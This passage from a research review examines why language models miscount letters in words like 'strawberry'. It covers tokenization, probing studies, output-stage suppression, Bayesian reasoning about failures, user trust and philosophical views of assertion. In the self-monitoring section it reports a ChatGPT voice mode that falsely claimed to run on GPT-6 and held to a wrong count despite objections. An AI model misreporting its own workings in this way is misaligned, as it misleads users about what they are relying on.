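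GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 15.1% to 81.6% without further training when the experimenters supplied the letters, which favours the view that miscounts are a performance limit. But this shows only that the model can count letters it is given, not that it could have recalled them. The strings also weren't words, so the test doesn't measure the memory of spellings that a model might use for "strawberry".

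### Building the spelling into the input

In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) removed the input problem by adding spelling to the model's embeddings. They averaged each token's usual embedding with a second list of numbers built from the token's first 16 bytes and their order, so tokens with similar spellings start out with something in common. They then trained pairs of small models on the same text, one with ordinary embeddings and one with the new kind.

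The largest pair of models, with about 900 million parameters each, was tested on spelling after being given three examples. The new embeddings raised accuracy at counting a letter from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. In a single trial with "strawberry", the ordinary model answered "2" and the model with the new embeddings answered "3".

Since the two models differed only in their embeddings, the missing letters must have caused some of the ordinary model's errors. But the improved model still miscounted nearly three times out of four, even though its input included the spelling. Its small size may explain this, since models this small also fail at almost all school mathematics problems. Both models also scored 0% at writing words backwards. They wrote the word forwards instead, which a model can do by repeating the token without using its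 letters.

The experiment also shows why spelling is hard to learn from ordinary text. Rabe and colleagues point out that GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens to encode 16 variants of "strawberry" with different capitals, spaces and punctuation. A model has to learn the letters of each token separately, although a person would see all 16 variants as the same word.

### What models can spell

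If models had never learned the letters in their tokens, they would fail at spelling as well as counting. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested this on single tokens of at least five lowercase letters. They gave each model three examples, such as "hello" followed by "h e l l o", and then a new token to spell. Llama-3-8B spelled 94.4% of nearly 20,000 tokens correctly. Amber, a model of similar size with a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9% correctly.

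So at least some models have learned the letters of most of their common tokens. This is strong evidence that Llama-3-8B's miscounts don't come from a general ignorance of spelling. A model could still miscount the letters of a particular word because it has the spelling wrong, and for Amber this would be a likely explanation.

Hiraoka and Inui next used probes to find out where the letters come from. A probe that read only a token's embedding could identify the first letter more than 80% of the time in three of the four models, but it did steadily worse on later letters. They tested the probes on tokens not used in the probes' training, so a probe could succeed only if embeddings encoded letters in a way that worked across tokens. Memorising each token's spelling would not have helped.

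While Llama-3-8B was spelling a word, the next letter became much easier for a probe to read about 45% of the way through the model's layers. In three of the four models, the sharpest improvement came at the layer where attention to the word was strongest. This fits a process of recall, in which the model attends to the token and retrieves the next letter. The letters were largely missing from the embedding, so the layers had to supply them. That is more informative than finding the next letter in the last layers, where a probe would be expected to find it because the model is about to output it.

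A model that can spell a word may still be unable to use its letters in other tasks, which is the kind of pattern that fragmentation describes. Hiraoka and Inui started from earlier findings that models can spell a whole token but fail to name the letter at a given position. They think models learn spelling as a separate task, and that success at it need not carry over to reversing a word or inserting a letter.

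Xu and Ma found a similar gap in models trained on computer code. These models could solve the counting tasks when asked for a Python program, but they did no better than general models when asked in ordinary words. Extra training in mathematics didn't help much either.

### Why spelling out and reasoning help

The best evidence that a large model can recall the letters when it miscounts is that it counts better if it reasons first. GPT-4o correctly answered 82.4% of Xu and Ma's questions about how often a letter occurs in a word, and close to 100% when it reasoned before answering. Nobody spelled the words out for it, so it must have recalled the letters from its weights. Most of its original errors therefore didn't come from not knowing the spelling.

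Once the model has written the letters as separate tokens, attention can compare each one with the r in the question, and the extra rounds of computation let the model keep a running total instead of reaching the answer in one go. For "strawberry", the working might look like this:

s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1, w 1, b 1, e 1, r 2, r 3, y 3

Zhang and colleagues found that telling a model to write down a running total worked better than telling it to think step by step. Without the instruction to keep a running total, the model sometimes noted whether each letter matched but did not keep count. With a running total, it needs only the previous total and the next letter at each step.

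Zhang and colleagues also argue that a model answering immediately can't count in principle, because it has a fixed number of layers however long the input is. Their theory doesn't support this, because it places such models in TC⁰, a class of circuits that can count. These circuits are built from gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on, which is a simple form of counting. A model's trouble with immediate answers therefore reflects what it has learned to do in a single pass, rather than a proven limit on what any such model could learn.

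Training a model on letter counting helped less reliably than reasoning did. When Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on questions about how often a letter occurs, its score on those questions rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its score for counting the distinct letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%, and it also got worse at giving a word's length. These scores should have risen too if the training had made spellings more available in general, so the training seems to have taught the model a narrower skill.

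These results support the performance view for the spelling claim, at least for GPT-4o, because the obstacle disappeared without anyone teaching the model or supplying the answer. They support it less clearly for the count claim, because a model can work out a count it didn't already have. To show that a model had the count all along, researchers would have to find the right number inside it while it was giving the wrong one.

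### The right count behind a wrong answer

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 questions about letters in words. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and the models did little better. Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" almost every time, while Llama models spread their answers about evenly over the three numbers.

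A model that always says "1" is answering without using the word, rather than counting badly. It would score much higher on a test with an ordinary mix of letters, where "1" is often right.

Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter of the alphabet and applied it to the hidden state at the end of the word. In most layers, the probes gave the right count more than 80% of the time, including for words they had not seen before. The count could be read from the hidden state whether or not the model then answered correctly.

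They conclude that the models often compute the right answer and then fail to express it. But a probe of this kind can do some of the counting itself. Suppose the hidden state for "strawberry" contained three separate signals, one for each r. A probe that gave each signal a weight of 1 would add them up and output 3, even if the model itself had not added them. High probe accuracy is therefore good evidence that the model has information about the letters, which is relevant to the spelling claim, but weaker evidence that the model has counted them.

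The information was also harder to read at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was above 90% in the early layers for individual tokens and above 80% at the end of the word, but it stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt. Some of the information seems to be lost between the word and the answer, which would make recall part of the problem.

To study the output stage, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to hidden states from earlier layers to show which answer the model would favour if it stopped there. They found that the wrong answer overtook the right one mainly in the last layers, and they describe this as suppression of the right answer.

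However, they ran this analysis only on questions that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer must take the lead at some layer. A late lead shows that the last layers favor "1", but not that they suppress a correct answer that was ahead. Another of their experiments is more persuasive. They copied the activity of one attention head in Qwen's final layer from a question the model got right into a run with a different word or letter. This made the first question's correct answer less likely, which suggests that the head suppresses that answer.

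### Nine rows of numbers

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) proposes another explanation for failures at the output stage. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final hidden state h by a row of learned numbers belonging to that token:

score(t) = wₜ · h

If the count lies along a direction in h that is nearly perpendicular to the rows for "1" to "9", it will have little effect on which digit the model prints. Garcia measured the cosine between the count's direction and the digits' rows, which is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine was never above 0.032, about what you would expect from unrelated directions.

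Garcia then retrained only the nine rows for digits in Qwen3-8B, which contain 36,864 parameters in total. Accuracy on letter counting rose from 49.3% to 98.0%.

That figure comes from a test in which the model could answer only with a digit. When it could choose any token, the model with the retrained rows gave the right digit 57.7% of the time. On Garcia's main task, counting how often a passage mentions something, the repaired model scored 0% when it wrote freely, because it began with other words and didn't produce a digit in time. Garcia presents the repair as a way to find the fault, not as a practical fix.

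The 98% result is also less independent of the probe results than it may seem. The nine trained rows are effectively a probe, since they turn a hidden state into a choice among nine digits and were trained on examples with the right answers. The result therefore confirms that a simple readout can get the count from the hidden state, but, as with the probes, it is unclear how much of the counting the readout itself does.

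Garcia got better results in free writing by adjusting the attention mechanism throughout the model, but letter counting still reached only 51.2%. The adjustment involved training on counting questions, so it may have taught the model something as well as removing an obstacle. Its success therefore doesn't show what the original model knew.

### Counting things the model can see

Two other studies from 2026 report that models represented the correct count internally but still answered incorrectly, in tasks that don't involve letters. In these tasks the model receives every item it has to count, so hidden letters can't be the cause of its errors.

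In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked models how many times "apple", a single token, appeared in a list that repeated it ten times. Llama-3.2-1B always answered "8" and Llama-3.2-3B always answered "14", although probes could read the right number from nearly every layer. Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to blocks of computation 85% to 93% of the way through the models. Switching off such a block changed the answer.

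Venkatesh describes these blocks as overwriting the correct count. The logit lens shows this in the 3B model, where the leading number was 10, the correct count, before the last such block and 14 after it. In the 1B model, however, the leading number changed from 12 to 8, so one wrong answer replaced another. A probe could also have done well by tracking the length of the prompt, since every extra "apple" made the prompt one token longer.

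Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B both miscounted when the words were separated by spaces but answered "10" when they were separated by commas. Larger Qwen models got it right either way. A model that counts ten apples with commas but not without them has the ability to count to ten, so its failure fits the pattern of a performance error.

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven models lists of 3 to 15 items. When a model gave the wrong length, a probe could recover the correct length 85% to 96% of the time. Lists of random strings were easier for every model to count than lists of common words, even though the random strings used about four times as many tokens per item. Ait Hou and colleagues say that this is not a general refutation of the tokenization explanation, and it couldn't refute that explanation for letter counting,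 because counting items doesn't require knowing which letters they contain.

The paper also found that similar errors can have different causes. Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B both tended to report odd lengths as even. Reversing and halving the output of one late block corrected about 20% of these errors in Qwen but only 5.5% in Gemma. Even in Qwen, the change made 182 correct answers wrong while fixing 84 wrong ones.

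This is a reason not to assume that a mechanism found in one model explains another model's miscounts. It also makes it risky to apply the late-overwriting explanation from lists of apples to the r's in "strawberry". The output-stage evidence for letters comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and it most strongly supports the claim that these models store information about letters but fail to use it.

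### From GPT-4o to the models of 2026

Scores from different studies don't reliably show progress, because the words and prompts can differ. GPT-4o counted letters correctly for 82% of Xu and Ma's words and 89% of Uzan and Pinter's. GPT-3.5, an older model, scored 79% on the same questions from Uzan and Pinter, only about ten percentage points below GPT-4o. Reasoning reduced the error rate more than the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o did, removing almost all of GPT-4o's errors on Xu and Ma's questions.

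In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, still got only about half of the longest strings right. Those strings had 30 to 40 letters, and most English words are much shorter.

By November 2025, the leading chatbots could answer the famous question about "strawberry", but Rabe and colleagues needed only a few attempts to find variants that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini got wrong. Gemini failed when they added an extra r to "strawberry" and included a distracting parenthesis. Made-up and misspelled words also caused errors. Like the TechRadar reporter, Rabe and colleagues suspect that companies had trained recent models on the "strawberry" question specifically, which would make unusual strings a better test.

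The errors with "cranberry" in April 2026 and "seventeen" in September show that the problem had not gone away, but not how common it was, because people share failures far more often than successes. The controlled tests described here used models well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their percentages shouldn't be taken as current error rates.

A 2024 model could already count the letters in ordinary words almost perfectly if it reasoned first. So when a much stronger model miscounts the letters in an ordinary word, the most likely explanation is that it answered without working through them.

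## How much one failure tells against a claim of knowledge

A miscount that comes from answering too quickly should lower confidence in a model's knowledge only so far. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far. Let K be the claim that the model knows something and F the failure. Then

odds of K after F = odds of K before F × P(F | K) / P(F | not K),

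where P(F | K) is the chance of the failure if the model knows and P(F | not K) is the chance if it doesn't. If a model that knows would fail almost as often as one that doesn't, the failure leaves the odds almost unchanged, however silly it looks.

Suppose a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry". The figures below are only illustrative.

| Claim | Odds before | Chance of a miscount if the model knows | Chance if it doesn't | Odds after |
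| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count claim | 4 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 to 2 |
| Spelling claim | 9 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 to 1 |
| Unrelated fact | 99 to 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 95 to 1 |

The probability that the model knows the count falls from 80% to 33%, and the probability that it knows the spelling falls from 90% to 75%. The probability that it knows the unrelated fact, that strawberries are edible, falls by less than 0.05 percentage points. It falls slightly because a model that doesn't know this fact is probably weak, and weak models miscount slightly more often.

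The miscount bears most directly on the claim that the model knows the count, because the question was only about the count. A model that knows the spelling can still make a mistake when recalling or counting the letters.

How much a miscount lowers the odds that a model knows the count also depends on what counts as knowing. Someone who thinks that knowing the count includes giving it when asked might put the chance of a miscount at 0.02 for a model that knows, which would cut the odds to 1 to 10. Someone who treats any stored information as knowledge might put it at 0.4, which would leave the odds at 2 to 1. A full calculation would also change the starting odds, since a looser standard is easier to meet. For someone who is certain that a model cannot know anything, the odds start at zero and stay there whatever the model answers.

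A direct test can easily outweigh the miscount. Suppose the model then spells "strawberry" correctly, which it would do 95% of the time if it knew the spelling and 5% if it didn't. The odds that it knows the spelling rise from 3:1 to 57:1, well above what they were before the miscount.

### Repeated failures and famous questions

If someone asks the same question in five new conversations and gets "two" every time, it is tempting to apply the ratio for the spelling claim five times. That would take the odds from 9 to 1 down to 1 to 27. But this treats the five answers as independent, and they probably have the same cause. The chance of two failures is

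P(F₁ and F₂ | K) = P(F₁ | K) × P(F₂ | F₁ and K).

A model that habitually answers "two" will almost certainly do so again, whether or not it can spell the word. The second ratio is then close to one, and the odds stay near 3 to 1.

The same problem arises in scoring tests. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a group of questions whose scores are perfectly correlated counts as a single observation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the same reasoning to repeated attempts at one question. By a standard formula, n questions with an average correlation of ρ count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions, so twenty letter-counting questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as about two.

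Miscounts of different words add evidence that a model can't count letters when it answers immediately, but they are much weaker evidence that it can't spell. Misspelling "strawberry" when asked to write it out letter by letter would be stronger evidence of that than another ten miscounts.

For a similar reason, success on a famous question is weak evidence of knowledge. Suppose a model that can count letters gets "strawberry" right 95% of the time, and one that can't gets it right 90% of the time because it has memorised the answer. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the model can count letters by only 1.06. If "cranberry" is less familiar and the rates are 95% and 40%, a correct answer there multiplies the odds by 2.4.

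Fascendini and colleagues tested whether models had memorised riddles by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking them to continue it word for word. Models were more likely to solve the riddles they had memorised.

Failure on a famous question can be more revealing, because it suggests that the model had neither the ability to answer it nor a memorised answer. According to the April announcement about "strawberry", ChatGPT could also handle another well-known question, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. When TechRadar's reporter tried it, GPT-5.5 still recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

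### Facts under a different tokenization

The near-equal chances for the unrelated fact are based on the assumption that a model's trouble with letters has little to do with its recall of facts. Researchers can examine this by splitting the same question into tokens differently. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual tokenization with a random, finer split and with one token per character, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 20 benchmarks. The models had not encountered the two alternative splits in training.

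Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual performance with random splits and 90.8% with single characters. Llama-3.1 kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2 kept 73.1% and 62.0%. These are the scores on two of the tests that most directly measure factual recall:

| Test and model | Usual tokens | Random splits | Single characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, Qwen-2.5 | 70.0% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1 | 76.6% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
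| TriviaQA, OLMo-2 | 70.0% | 47.8% | 35.2% |
| WikidataQA, Qwen-2.5 | 81.2% | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| WikidataQA, Llama-3.1 | 78.6% | 66.2% | 60.6% |
| WikidataQA, OLMo-2 | 73.2% | 44.4% | 41.0% |

These scores let us estimate some of the probabilities in Bayes' rule instead of guessing them. Suppose that a model knows a trivia fact if it answers correctly with the usual tokens. Then, with single-character tokens, Qwen answered incorrectly on at least 5% of the TriviaQA facts it knew, and OLMo on at least half. If a model almost never guesses a fact it doesn't know, a wrong answer with single-character tokens multiplies the odds that it knows the fact by roughly 0.05 for Qwen and 0.5 for OLMo, so the mistake is strong evidence of ignorance for Qwen but weak evidence for OLMo.

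Splitting text into characters raised Llama's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5% but lowered its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by 13.6 percentage points. If tokenization had been limiting its recall of facts by hiding letters, splitting the text should have improved both scores, although the unfamiliar format may have cancelled out some of the benefit.

Zheng and colleagues also found that Llama could repeat 92% of unusually split words correctly but was barely better than chance at distinguishing them from real misspellings. The version without instruction training repeated almost as many words correctly, yet it wrote garbled text when given a whole prompt split into single characters. So its garbled replies are poor evidence that it didn't recognise the words.

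### Other languages and unfamiliar names

Tests in English alone overstate how well models handle unusual tokenization. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran a similar experiment in 27 languages. When words were split at random, average scores fell by 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B, relative to their usual level. When words were split into single characters, scores fell by 41%, 16% and 21% respectively. Scores tended to fall more in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits finely, and most of the loss remained when the new split had about as many tokens as the usual one.

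On the multilingual exam questions in Global-MMLU-Lite, random splits lowered scores by 20%, 9% and 10%. Ghosh and Jyothi also changed the tokens of the instructions and answer choices, so some of the drop may come from misreading the question rather than failing to recall the fact. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast between languages in a task about how events relate in time. Accuracy was lower when dates were split more finely in Hausa (a correlation of −0.58) but not in English (0.06).

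Another approach is to change the name in a question. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on about 14,700 facts, using both the title of a Wikipedia article and other names that redirect to it. Aliases and abbreviations changed the results most, followed by misspellings and other common errors, then by changes in punctuation, capitals or accents. Pythia-12B, an older model, gave the right birthplace for both "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee", but it called Stan Coveleski a baseball player and "Stan Covaleski" an actor.

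An alias is spelled correctly, so if aliases do more harm than misspellings, the main obstacle is probably an unfamiliar name rather than incorrect spelling. Misspellings may hardly matter for well-known people, since the three models in *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reliably matched slightly misspelled names of public figures to the right person.

A change of script can hurt performance far more. Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, asked models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to the same person. When the question was in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 35.1% of matching pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari, the script Marathi normally uses.

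Much of the problem was a bias towards "no". Adding one fixed number to the model's preference for "yes" raised its average accuracy across matching and non-matching pairs from 52.5% to 87.9%. A wrong "no" was therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't tell the pairs apart. Tokenization is also a plausible cause, because the Devanagari names took about three times as many tokens. But automatically converting them into Latin letters didn't reliably help, even though it shortened them considerably, whereas using the conventional Latin spellings did help.

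Correlations between splitting and errors are harder to interpret. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) found that three of four models tended to get geography questions wrong when the tokenizer had split the words badly. But tokenizers tend to split rare place names more, and models have read less about those places. Pawar and colleagues call bad tokenization a weak cause of errors. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found the opposite with Arabic place names in reading tasks, where models did worst on names that were a single token, especially if that token was also an ordinary word.

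### Whether letter errors predict factual errors

None of these experiments tests whether a model also gets facts wrong about the words it misspells or whose letters it miscounts. Researchers could test this directly by asking one model about the letters and the meanings of the same thousand words, then checking whether the errors fall on the same words. They would have to compare equally common words, since rare words are likely to be harder in both respects. Comparing different models would reveal less, because weaker models do worse at most things.

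When Rabe and colleagues added spelling to a small model's embeddings, its accuracy at counting letters more than doubled, but its TriviaQA score went from 2.4% to 1.6%, and its score on NaturalQuestions, another test of factual recall, stayed at 1.7%. The models with and without spelling both answered so few of these questions correctly that the tests could hardly have detected a benefit. Accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 67.6% to 71.6%, so information about spelling may help slightly with some factual questions, but this does not show that a miscount predicts a factual error.

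### Confident mistakes and self-monitoring

A critic can accept all this and still object to the model's confidence. If the model can't detect its own error on something so easy to check, the critic may see no reason to trust it when it sounds equally sure about medicine or history.

On this objection, the miscount is indirect evidence against the model's other answers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and that the chance of a confident miscount is 10% if it is and 50% if it isn't. After one such miscount, the 80% falls to 44%. Suppose also that confident factual answers are right 98% of the time if confidence is a good guide and 90% of the time if it isn't. The miscount then raises the chance that a confident factual answer is wrong from 3.6% to 6.4%.

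With these invented figures, the risk of error nearly doubles. That matters to someone who believes an answer only because it sounded confident. It matters little for the claim that strawberries are edible, because users can check that themselves and have probably seen models get it right many times.

The calculation also assumes that a model monitors itself equally well on every subject. If its confidence is unreliable only about letters, a confident miscount is little evidence about its reliability in medicine. The "seventeen" video suggests a wider problem because the voice mode also made a mistake about itself. Landymore reports that it claimed to be running on GPT-6 when it was using an older model. It could have passed the question to a stronger model but didn't, even after the user repeatedly objected. An OpenAI employee conceded that the user had a "good point" in asking why it hadn't.

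Other anecdotes are mixed. In TechRadar's test, ChatGPT admitted its "cranberry" mistake when the reporter questioned it. This is only weak evidence that the model monitors its own errors well, since a model may also back down when it is right. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) quotes a reasoning model that correctly counted three r's in "strawberry", then wrote that it must be wrong because it remembered two. It eventually answered "three".

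People extend their distrust from one subject to another. In an experiment reported in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants bet on whether an AI system's answers were right. After the system made confident mistakes on one type of question, either mathematics or trivia, they bet less on both types, though the drop was a little over half as large for the other type. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes earlier experiments which found that errors on easy tasks lower people's estimates of a system's accuracy more than errors on hard ones.

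Doubting someone's knowledge of other subjects after one basic failure is sensible with people, since an adult who can't count the letters in a short word probably can't do advanced mathematics either. It works less well with language models, because the tasks that are easy for them differ from those that are easy for people. How much one failure should reduce trust in a model's other answers depends on how often its confident answers are right in each subject, which researchers can measure directly.

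Attributing an error to the tokenizer can also make people trust a model too much. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) describes earlier research in which people distrusted an automated system more after seeing it make errors, unless they were told why it might make them. But the explanation also led people to rely on the system when they shouldn't have. A miscount caused by tokenization may not show that a model is ignorant of history, but knowing the cause gives people no reason to believe what the model says about history.

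## What follows for saying that a model knows or asserts something

Someone might report a miscount by writing that ChatGPT "knows" there are two r's in "strawberry". That can't be right on any view of language models, because nobody can know something false. Four other verbs might be accurate:

- The model *says* that there are two. This commits the writer to very little, since a clock can say that it is noon.
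- It *encodes* a count of two, meaning that some state inside it carries that number.
- It *believes* that there are two.
- It *asserts* that there are two, which means putting this forward as true and, on many accounts, taking responsibility for it.

A clock displays the time without believing it, and a liar asserts something he doesn't believe, so even a complete account of what a model encodes and believes would leave open whether it asserted anything when it answered "two".

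### What an assertion requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, to assert something is to claim that it is the case. Assertion is a speech act, like asking a question or giving an order. People can also utter a sentence without asserting it. Someone who says "If 'strawberry' has two r's, I'll eat my hat" hasn't asserted that the word has two r's, and neither has a model that writes that line for a child in a story.

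Many philosophers think a special rule governs assertion, but they disagree about what it is. The table applies the main proposals to the answer "two".

| Proposed rule | Does the answer "two" break it? |
| --- | --- |
| Assert only what you know | Yes, because it is false |
| Assert only what is true | Yes |
| Assert only what you believe | Only if the model doesn't believe it |
| Assert only what you have good reason to believe | It depends on the model's grounds for saying "two" |

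Timothy Williamson defends the knowledge rule, which says that people may assert only what they know. It explains why you shouldn't tell someone their lottery ticket has lost before you have seen the result, however long the odds, and why "How do you know that?" is a natural response to an assertion. But "Are you sure?" is just as natural, and most philosophers don't conclude that people may assert only what they are certain of.

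The knowledge rule also seems too strict. If you tell a friend that you have a cat at home, unaware that thieves have just taken it, what you say is false but reasonable to say. Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher, Stella, who believes in creationism but recognises that the evidence favours evolution. When Stella tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, she seems to speak properly even though she doesn't believe it. Her case counts against both the knowledge rule and the belief rule.

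Experiments on ordinary speakers first seemed to support the knowledge rule. In a 2013 study by John Turri, most participants said that a woman who mistakenly believed she owned a 1990 Rolex should not tell a guest that she owned one. Later studies asked whether such statements were permissible or appropriate, and most participants accepted them if the speaker had good reason to believe them. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann found that people had taken "should" in the earlier questions to mean what would best serve the speaker's aims. The newer results favour the rule about good reasons, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not treat the matter as settled.

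An assertion that breaks the rule is still an assertion, so the falsehood of "two" is no evidence that the model didn't assert it. It is harder to say whether any such rule applies to a language model. Other accounts define asserting something as committing oneself to defend it against reasonable challenges or else take it back.

### Whether models can assert anything

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, people rely on chatbots because their answers are informative often enough, and informing people is arguably part of a chatbot's purpose. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with text, such as asking, warning and pretending, and a false sentence is a problem in an answer but not in a short story. Third, chatbots often defend and explain what they have said, and withdraw it when someone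 shows that it is wrong.

Letter-counting errors give mixed evidence about whether models withdraw mistaken claims. ChatGPT took back its answer about "cranberry", but its voice mode stuck to its count for "seventeen". This doesn't show that the voice mode asserted nothing, since people also stick to claims they should withdraw.

The main objections are that chatbots lack something assertion requires: understanding, beliefs and intentions, a grasp of other minds, or the right relation to the rules. For example, ants that happen to trace a true sentence in the sand assert nothing, because they don't intend to say anything. Some philosophers add that a speaker must be able to get something wrong on purpose, whereas a machine can only malfunction. On this view, a model that answers "two" is malfunctioning like a stopped clock and hasn't misinformed anyone.

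Williams and Bayne reply that models may have states that function partly as intentions do. In 2023 Eric Todd and colleagues found compact internal states that represent tasks, such as translating into Spanish or finding a word's opposite. By editing these states, researchers could make a model start or stop the task in many contexts. This is some evidence of states that guide action, but a critic can still object that users and developers supply the goals. Press officers make assertions even though an employer sets the goals they speak for, which weakens the objection.

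*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that models can't understand causal relations, that understanding other minds requires understanding causal relations, and that speech acts require understanding other minds. The last premise is doubtful even for people. Williams and Bayne point out that children under three arguably can't reason about what others think, yet a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is doing something close to asserting that she went there.

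Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements. An asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think that models trained for correctness may meet the first requirement but not the second. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, being open to sanction has three parts:

1. Others keep track of how credible the speaker is.
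2. The speaker is sensitive to this.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People can track how often a chatbot miscounts letters, and human ratings during training can change how it answers. But losing credibility is bad for the chatbot only if it has interests, which would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the third condition with a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button marked "inaccurate". The thermometer meets the first two conditions, but it doesn't assert the temperature.

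The thermometer shows that responding to complaints isn't enough. It is less clear that the thermometer falls short because it lacks interests, since it also can't explain a reading, defend it or tell a report from a joke. Williams and Bayne also note that losing credibility isn't bad for young children in any robust sense. They conclude that chatbots, like toddlers, are "proto-asserters", which have some of the features of assertion or have them only in part. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel have questioned whether the idea of performing a speech act to some degree makes sense.

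Two other proposals try to avoid the dispute. One treats a chatbot as a proxy, like a child whose father sends her to a shop to ask for flour. The father, not the child, makes the request. But when ChatGPT answers "two", it is hard to say who plays the father's role, since nobody at OpenAI chose or approved the answer. Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the proxy view therefore leaves nobody responsible for what chatbots say. He thinks we must either accept that chatbots don't speak or broaden our idea of responsibility.

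The other proposal is that users play make-believe with the chatbot, as children do when they use a cardboard box as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot is a better prop than a pocket calculator but no closer to being a speaker.

Cappelen and Dever argue that chatbots have beliefs and intentions. As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, people reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and they recognise this in chatbots too. Only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so chatbots must have both. The starting observation is the weak point, because "It answered my question" may be true of a chatbot only in the loose sense in which it is true of a search engine, and that sense doesn't imply any beliefs.

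Proto-assertion fits the evidence best, because chatbots clearly have some of the features needed for assertion and clearly lack others. But the label doesn't settle who is to blame for a false answer, so saying that a model "proto-asserted" a wrong letter count is less useful than describing what it did, such as whether it defended or withdrew the count.

### Whether the answer is bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, call a chatbot's false statements "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than lies or "hallucinations", both of which would require some concern for the truth. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt explains that liars misrepresent the facts or their own beliefs. Bullshitters need do neither, but they misrepresent their "enterprise" by seeming to try to get things right when they don't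 care whether they do.

*ChatGPT is bullshit* distinguishes hard bullshit, which involves trying to deceive people about the nature of the enterprise, from soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. It argues that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because its designers built it to seem to describe the world accurately rather than to actually do so. Since bullshit can be true, the label would apply to the answer "three" as much as to "two".

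In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, three philosophers call the word "hallucination" misleading and potentially damaging. They are right that it is a poor word for a miscount, because a hallucination is a kind of false perception, and a model that receives "strawberry" as token 101830 has no letters to perceive.

The claim about design is more doubtful because, as Millière and Buckner note, later training can reward factual accuracy. Hicks and colleagues could reply that a model trained to be accurate still doesn't care about accuracy, but neither does a thermometer, and nobody calls its readings bullshit, because they depend on the temperature. A better test is whether an answer depends on the facts. By that test, "bullshit" is a reasonable description of the answers from the small Gemma and Qwen models that said "1" to almost every question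 about letters, but not of GPT-4o-mini's answers when it goes through separated letters one at a time and usually gets the count right.

### One wrong answer, six verdicts

Suppose a model answers a sincere question by writing "'Strawberry' has two r's." The main views describe this sentence differently, and most of their descriptions can be tested.

| View | What the sentence is | What would support this |
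| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure as ignorance | A false belief, or a guess | The model also relies on "two" in other tasks, or misspells the word |
| Failure as a performance limit | A slip | It answers "three" once it has spelled the word |
| Belief as disposition | An in-between case | It acts as if there are three r's in some situations and two in others |
| Belief as fragmented | A statement by a fragment without access to the truth | The spelling is missing from its hidden states when it counts, but present when someone asks for it |
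| Knowledge as stored information | A statement against stored information | Its hidden states contain the right count, and editing that count changes its answers in other tasks |
| No knower | No assertion, and no belief | Arguments about what belief and assertion require, since no result about letters would settle it |

Several of these can be true together. A model might have the spelling stored, fail to retrieve it when counting, and answer correctly after writing it out. That would support the slip, the in-between case and the fragment.

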